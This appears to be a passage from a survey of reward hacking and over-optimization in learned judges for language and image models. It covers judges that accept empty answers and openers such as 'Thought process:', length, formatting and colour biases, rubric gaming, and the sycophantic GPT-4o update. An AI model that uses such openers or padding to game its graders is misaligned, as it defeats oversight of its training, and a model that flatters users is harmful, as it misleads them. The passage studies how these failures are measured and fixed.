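To find out how common the weakness was, the team gave judges ten responses that contained no answer, using five sets of questions. Any YES was therefore a false positive. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including versions in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives the false-positive rates for judges available in mid-2025. Its last two columns compare a blank space with an opener on AIME competition problems.

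| Judge | Average | Highest | Blank space, AIME | "Thought process:", AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 17.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 34.4% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 50.5% | 87.0% |
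| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

General-Verifier is a model trained specifically to check answers. Its average false-acceptance rate is low, but it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of the AIME problems. This matters because a policy in training needs only one response that works.

### Whether the opener earns the reward

The blank space works as a control, because if a judge accepts a blank as often as an opener, the opener can't be the reason. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a blank in 89.0% of cases and "Thought process:" in 90.9%, so the words made almost no difference. On AIME, the same words raised its acceptance rate by 64 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted blanks on AIME more often than it accepted the opener. So only some of these failures resemble the apple with a label, since in the others the judge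 apparently didn't need a written claim to accept the answer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest an explanation for the failures of large judges. Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response it was supposed to grade. If other large models do this too, they will output YES whenever they can solve the problem. The team tested this by removing the question from the prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is also risky there, since a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers written in words are equivalent.

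The AIME results suggest how the two causes might combine. "Thought process:" made a large difference when the judge had the question and none when it did not. Perhaps the opener leads the judge to supply the solution that would normally follow it, but the experiments don't show this directly.

Asking judges to reason before their verdict did not reliably help. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five samples, the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell to 50.9%, but the rate for the 7B model rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

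Exact wording matters less than one might expect, at least in English. The team searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known openers and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted on 50.0% of GSM8K problems. A filter that blocks known phrases would therefore miss others. Translation had a much larger effect. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of the same problems, the Chinese equivalent on 25.0%, the Spanish "Respuesta" on 1.9% and the Japanese version on 0.5%. CLIP's response to writing also depends on language. Goh and colleagues found no case in which it connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

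### Retraining the judge on unfinished answers

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on many openers with nothing after them. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work and sampled 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each one, and the team kept only the first sentence, typically something like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They labelled all 20,000 fragments NO, checked that none matched the ten test responses, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call the resulting models Master-RMs.

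The 7B version accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It did not become too strict with real answers. On 500 responses graded by five of the researchers, its agreement with their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's and higher than the 0.80 of the model it started from.

The added fragments were responsible for only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, was trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples, but without the fragments. Its false positive rate averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model, so ordinary training on graded answers and a stricter prompt had already removed most of the false positives. The fragments mainly helped with the remaining weak spots, where Multi-sub RM's rate reached 11.5%. Training would push a policy toward such spots, so the fragments may matter more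 than the averages suggest.

These tests used fixed phrases, though, and a policy trained against a Master-RM could produce others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work study phrases that come late in a solution, such as those that signal reflection or self-checking.

### Assertions that an answer is correct

The textual equivalent of a sticker reading "iPod" would be a sentence like "This answer is correct and fully verified." None of the ten test responses contains such a claim. "Solution" introduces an answer without stating that it is correct, and there is little direct evidence about how judges respond to bare assertions.

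*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* summarizes the most closely related results, which come from judges that compare or score responses without a reference answer. Raina and colleagues appended short phrases to poor responses and made judges considerably more likely to prefer them. Wang and colleagues placed "wait, let me think about it" between two candidate responses, and large reasoning models then chose the later one more often. Both results show that judges respond to wording that adds nothing to the answer. Assertions of correctness may well work the same way, especially when the judge has no reference answer to check them against, but these experiments did not test them separately.

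### When the claim and the work share a medium

In both settings, text that normally accompanies the content can earn the reward without it. Photographs of shops often contain the shop's name, and worked solutions often begin with "Let's solve this step by step." The evidence for this explanation is stronger for CLIP, where Goh and colleagues identified individual neurons that respond to both a thing and the word for it. Language judges plausibly associate such openers with good solutions, but nobody in these studies traced that association inside the model.

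The fixes to the training data are also similar. The Master-RM fragments break the link between openers and correct answers. *Less is More* (2023) filtered out or blurred the text in CLIP's training images, and reports that this made the model more robust.

The parallel fails when a developer tries to penalize the claim itself. In a picture, writing is distinct from a turtle, and a program can detect it. CLIP's embedding also retains information about the writing. *Dyslexify* (2025) added false labels to photographs and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the added word from the models' internal activity. At the final layer, the probes were more than 99% accurate for every model tested. A developer can therefore subtract a penalty for lettering without changing the rest of the score. The penalty would wrongly lower the scores of correct pictures when the prompt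 asks for a street sign or a book cover, but for "six turtles" it removes the exploit and leaves a correct picture's score unchanged.

In a written answer, the claim and the work are both text, so a penalty on "Let's solve this problem step by step" would also lower the scores of thousands of correct solutions that start that way. The Master-RM data avoids this by keeping complete solutions, including their openers, and rejecting only the fragments. For mathematics, a developer can also require the final answer in a marked place and have a program reject any response that leaves it empty, which would have stopped "Thought Process:". Neither method helps with a wrong derivation that ends in "we have checked this result", because the judge still has to do its original task of checking the derivation to decide whether that sentence deserves credit.

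## Favoured traits pushed too far

Many failures start from traits people want. People tend to prefer a colourful picture to a dull one and a thorough answer to a curt one, so a judge trained on their choices learns to reward colour and thoroughness. An optimizer can then add far more of these traits than anyone would have chosen.

### Why a good sign fails at the extremes

A judge learns how people respond to a trait only over the range in its training data. Suppose 2s − s² measures how much people like a picture with colour saturation s, so that liking peaks at s = 1 and then falls. If the training pictures have saturations spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the best straight line through people's ratings rises by 1.2 for each unit of s. The line fits these ratings well but never turns down. An optimizer that follows it to s = 2 produces an image that scores higher than any training picture,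 though people like it no better than one with no colour at all. Real judges are more complex than a straight line, but they also have no data on where the peak lies.

A judge may also favour a trait only because it often accompanies what people want. Long answers often contain more information, so a judge can predict people's choices fairly well by rewarding length. An optimizer can then add length without adding information. Wang and colleagues call such traits, including verbosity and high-contrast images, "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many human criteria into one score. They argue that policies amplify these features because doing so is easier than reasoning better.

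### Saturated colours and simplified scenes

The trait that gets exaggerated depends on the judge. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and three co-authors trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between images.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the things the prompt names.
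- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They tracked eight scores during training, including several that served as a reward in none of the runs.

Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, until the images looked oversaturated and unreal. HPS and a separate aesthetic score rose, while scores for showing the right objects and matching the prompt fell. The run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM produced simpler scenes with the objects in the centre, which presumably makes the objects easy to recognize. This raised the reward but lowered scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, though the images were still oversaturated.

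Using CLIP as the reward has a similar effect. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The CLIP score rose by 7.27%, while two scores that predict human preference fell by 2.78% and 4.38%.

All four Janus-Pro runs also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Nobody likes these, so they are not a favoured trait. To find out how judges treat them, the team collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artifacts for the same prompt, and recorded which image each judge scored higher. In the table, accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

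| Judge | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the result for HPS is not statistically distinguishable from chance. HPS therefore seems to reward colour but neither reward nor penalize artifacts, which leaves the generator free to produce them. The detector and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, perhaps because a racket with a bent frame is still recognizable as a racket. Only MANIQA and the Aesthetic Score rated the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain.

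### A reward for avoiding artifacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the team's own addition. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the relative probability of the answer "no" as the score:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

An automatic procedure rewrites the question given to the model while keeping the model's weights fixed. It uses about 200 labelled images to find wordings that separate clean images from flawed ones. One resulting prompt contains instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate surrealism.

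The team then repeated the training runs on Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, adding ArtifactReward to each reward. GPT-4o graded the images for a benchmark called WISE.

| Reward in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
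| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

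Realism rose in every case. Whenever the reward included HPS, the aesthetic grade fell by 0.06 to 0.09, though it stayed above that of the starting model. The team attributes the fall to less exaggerated colour. If that is right, GPT-4o also gives higher aesthetic grades to images with strong colour, and a held-out judge that shares the reward's bias is a poor check on that reward.

The table also shows that training on HPS alone does not always make images worse, since it made the smaller model's pictures more realistic but the larger model's less realistic. The smaller model may have improved because it started out so much worse that it still had room to improve in ways that HPS measures correctly. The gains from ArtifactReward may be overstated, because ArtifactReward and the grader are both vision-language models and may miss the same flaws.

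### One picture for every prompt

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion with DRaFT, a method that backpropagates from the judge's score through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. Unlike reinforcement learning, DRaFT uses the judge's gradient. With HPS as the reward, it also made images more colourful and less photorealistic, so the exaggeration doesn't depend on access to the gradient. After a longer run on more prompts, with a mix of preference and aesthetic scores as the reward, the generator sometimes produced elaborate images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

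DRaFT also reduced variety. The team trained on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, with the aesthetics predictor as the reward. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced very similar high-scoring pictures. This follows from the objective. For a generator that draws images x from a distribution p,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\,r(x)\,] \;\le\; \max_x r(x)$$

and the two sides are equal only if the generator draws nothing but top-scoring images. The aesthetics predictor never sees the prompt, so the same picture can be the best response to "cat" and to "horse". People like variety, but variety belongs to a set of images, and a judge that scores one image at a time cannot reward it.

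Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety in two ways. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent the collapse. Adding a reward for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and made the pictures overly stylized.

### Length as a substitute for quality

In language, length is the best-documented example of a favoured trait pushed too far. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains votes from a technical forum, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. On WebGPT, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens.

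To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length and peaks at a target L:

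$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

On WebGPT, simulated annotators (language models standing in for people) preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Even if the annotators liked longer answers, that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy added description to make its answers longer.

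The training data favoured longer responses only mildly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length, and it picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the choice, the correlation disappeared. Accuracy also fell to 52.6%, so the model had learned little about what people preferred apart from length.

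### What newer judges favour

Some newer judges do not reward length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer version, and −1 means it always chose the other.

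| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. If this small sample is representative, most of the judges exaggerated a slight human preference for markdown, much as the WebGPT reward model did with length.

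By late 2026, padding an answer had become a disadvantage with LLM judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, added an irrelevant feature, such as padding, to one answer in each pair, and counted how often the verdict changed beyond the changes that came from asking again. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalised it despite instructions in the prompt to ignore length.

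Emotional tone still affected the 2026 judges about as much as the older ones. It had a similar effect on typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. None of these tests measured flattery, since the rewritten answers were cheerful, sad, angry or fearful but did not praise the user or agree with them.

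These are single comparisons, and even a small bias can matter much more in training. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples eight equally good answers, four of them with bold text, and the judge gives the bold ones an extra 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the bold answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, as if the bonus had been 100 times larger. Differences in quality normally dilute this effect, but once the policy's answers are about equally good, style may account for most of the difference in their scores.

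A judge that penalizes padding could instead push a policy towards answers that leave out useful explanation. Length is only one of many traits that reward models can favour. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a single bias can redirect optimization towards other traits that correlate with quality.

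### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that rubrics can still encourage excess, even though they state what a good answer needs instead of leaving a model to infer it from preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that an LLM judge marked as met.

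In the medical run with the more accurate of two training judges, three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

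Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what they rewarded. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that require correctness or penalize unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a medical answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be bloated or subtly wrong. During training, the share of presence items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

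Recent judges tend to penalize padding, which may partly explain their verdicts without a rubric. But the increase in false claims suggests that the answers did get worse. The evidence that the balance of the rubrics caused this is correlational, because the team did not retrain the policy with reweighted rubrics.

### When people share the judge's taste

A lone brace is obvious to any reader, but a vivid picture or a long, well-formatted answer looks like good work, so people may need to see many of them, or check the facts, before they object. Sometimes people prefer the exaggerated version, and a human rating may then confirm the judge's error instead of exposing it. For example, Reward Bias Substitution cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

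After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, the model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Responses generated during training have no user ratings, so a model presumably predicted them, though OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI says the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,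 published a few days earlier, says the company put too much weight on short-term feedback.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements for the separate changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small group of users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such problems on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good.

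## Scores that rise while quality does not

A developer can detect over-optimization only by comparing the optimized score with a second measure not used in the optimization. Researchers have used human raters, large models and answer keys for this. They found that part of the rise in score is usually real improvement, at least at first, and that the size of that part depends on the judge, the generator and the strength of the optimization.

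### Measuring the gap

The experimenter varies the strength of the optimization, for example by changing the number of samples n, the guidance scale or the KL divergence from the starting model. At each setting, the optimized judge and a held-out judge score the same outputs. The two scores need a common scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold score to a variance of one.

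A gap between the two curves doesn't mean that the outputs are getting worse. Suppose that the proxy score X̂ is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Outputs with a proxy score of x̂ then have an average gold score of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

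If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, three quarters of any gain in the proxy score is real. The proxy overstates the progress, but the gold score never falls, even under strong optimization. A falling gold score therefore suggests that the proxy has errors other than this simple noise.

The check has to use a different judge because new prompts alone are not enough. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, tracks a reward model's score on prompts kept out of training, which can show whether the gains carry over to other prompts. But the score appears to come from the reward model used in training, and if so, the check repeats that model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

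### Raters who disagreed with CLIP

The best-known comparison for images comes from OpenAI. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters and compared two ways of steering it towards a caption. In CLIP guidance, each denoising step shifts the model's predicted mean μ for the next image in the direction that improves the match with the caption c:

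$$\hat\mu = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

Here x_t is the current noisy image, f and g are CLIP's two encoders, Σ is the predicted variance and s is the guidance scale. The alternative, classifier-free guidance, amplifies the difference between the generator's own predictions with and without the caption, and does not use CLIP.

Nichol and colleagues raised both guidance scales and tracked several automatic measures on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. On the measures of realism and variety that did not use CLIP, classifier-free guidance was as good or better at almost every setting. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for CLIP instead of matching the captions better, so they had people judge the images.

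Raters saw two images and chose the one that matched the caption better or, in a separate test, the one that looked more like a photograph. A tie counted as half a win for each. The team first used such comparisons to find the best scale for each method, and then collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. They converted the results into Elo scores, which work like Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale:

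$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\sigma_i - \sigma_j)/400}}$$

| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP guidance (scale 2.0) | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance (scale 3.0) | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By this formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance 71% of the time on photorealism and 62% on caption match. The second result matters more because the CLIP score is supposed to measure caption match. CLIP guidance would still beat unguided sampling 69% of the time on caption match, but only 52% on photorealism. Much of the improvement in caption match was therefore real, but the CLIP score exaggerated it and ranked the two guidance methods in the wrong order.

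These votes show that CLIP ranked the methods incorrectly. Adversarial patterns may have raised the scores, or CLIP may have rewarded visible details that people cared less about. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The team also used different CLIP models to guide the images and to score them. The guiding model was a larger CLIP that the team had trained on noisy images, and the scoring model was one that OpenAI had already released. The two shared a training objective and some of their data. The inflated scores carried over from the guiding model to the scoring model, so different weights are not enough to make a judge independent.

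CLIP did better when the team used it only to choose among finished images. They compared GLIDE with DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, with and without selecting DALL-E's images by CLIP score. At one sampling setting, selection raised DALL-E's win rate against GLIDE from 17% to 29% on caption match and from 9% to 11% on photorealism. At the other setting, caption match improved by a similar amount, but photorealism fell from 16% to 13%. This selection, a form of best-of-n, can only return images that the generator produced without CLIP's help, so they are less likely to contain patterns that exploit CLIP.

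### Why another study found the opposite

The VQGAN-CLIP study by Crowson and colleagues also tested both versions of GLIDE, and its raters preferred the CLIP-guided one. That version, the best of the methods compared with VQGAN-CLIP, averaged 3.3 out of 5 for fit with the prompt, while the classifier-free version averaged 2.3. The CLIP-guided version scored higher on ten of the twelve prompts and tied on the other two.

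The instruction to put fit above image quality partly explains this, because it gave little weight to realism, where CLIP guidance had done worst. But Nichol and colleagues' raters had also judged that classifier-free guidance matched captions better, so there must be other reasons.

One possible explanation for the reversal is the generator. OpenAI had not released the full GLIDE, so Crowson and colleagues tested the small public version, whose main model has 300 million parameters. OpenAI had removed pictures of people, along with some violent and hateful images, from that version's training data. Size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Nichol and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on the full data, and classifier-free guidance raised its caption-match Elo from −136.4 to 70.9. The missing data may matter more, because classifier-free guidance can only amplify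 what the generator has learned, whereas CLIP can add information from its own training. When Nichol and colleagues guided the filtered model with a CLIP trained on unfiltered data, it produced some recognizable facial expressions.

The prompts also differed. Crowson and colleagues wrote their own, drawing on their experience with such models but without knowing how the models would do on these particular prompts. Their prompts included "a charcoal drawing of a cathedral" and "the universal library trending on artstation". Such style words are common in the web captions CLIP learned from, while the MS-COCO captions mostly describe ordinary scenes.

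The two results are compatible if a weaker generator has more room for real improvement, as the Janus-Pro experiments suggested. A strong generator with everyday captions would have less to gain from CLIP, so more of the rise in its score would come from CLIP's errors. However, twelve prompts are too few to establish this, and neither team varied one factor at a time.

### Human labelers and garbled summaries

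*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already measured the gap between a reward model's scores and human preferences in language. The team trained policies against a reward model to summarize Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

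Reading a few of the most optimized summaries was enough to see that they were bad. The summary of a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Others repeated the same misspellings and complaints, though they still conveyed the gist of the posts.

The study also shows that a metric can become less reliable even when nobody optimizes for it. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model trained by imitation. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. A held-out judge needs to be tested on the optimized policy's outputs, because its accuracy on earlier outputs may not carry over.

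### Curves from a synthetic gold score

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They produced 100,000 labels by comparing pairs of responses and always marking the one the model scored higher as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO.

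With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas described the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient a gives the initial rate of improvement in the best-of-n formula, and b determines how quickly over-optimization cancels that improvement. Their values differ between the two methods. The team chose the formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula fails near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

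With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score in the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 2, where its derivative, a − 2bd, is zero. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

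In this example, the first 16 samples bring 90% of the possible gain, and drawing seven times the optimal 147 samples loses only 5% of it. Halving b, which represents a more robust judge, doubles the peak gold score and moves the peak to about 24 million samples. With the original values of a and b, the reinforcement learning formula peaks much later than best-of-n sampling, at log d = a/b − 1 = 3, or a KL divergence of about 400 nats. Real coefficients differ between the methods, so this comparison shows only that the logarithm makes the decline set in more slowly.

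Larger proxies were more robust, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. In reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly the same as the proxy grew, and only b fell. They attribute b mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training data, where its scores track quality less closely. On this view, a larger proxy is better largely because its scores still track quality on text less like its training data.

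More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, although the coefficients followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not help.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team compared only these two sizes and warns that models capable of deliberately manipulating their judge might not follow this pattern.

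Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

In these runs, the KL penalty, which many developers use to prevent over-optimization, surprisingly did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run sooner. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The team turned the penalty off for all other experiments but cautions that the result may depend strongly on training settings.

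### What later measurements changed

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods also over-optimized, even though they had no separate proxy model to exploit.

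Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about the others. At best, a policy can pick the top response among those covered, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only like the square root of log m. Limiting the KL divergence to K gives a second bound of the same form. Together they limit the gain in gold score to

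$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound suggests how far to optimize. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further optimization can't bring further gains and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 additional nats. For best-of-n, that corresponds to ten times as many samples.

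To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the root explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. The pattern remained when added noise changed a third of the labels. The team used best-of-n and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning, but trained no policy and used no human preferences.

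Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs also has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model each round, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Wang and colleagues summarize later work as finding that retraining slows over-optimization, but the gains shrink with each round.

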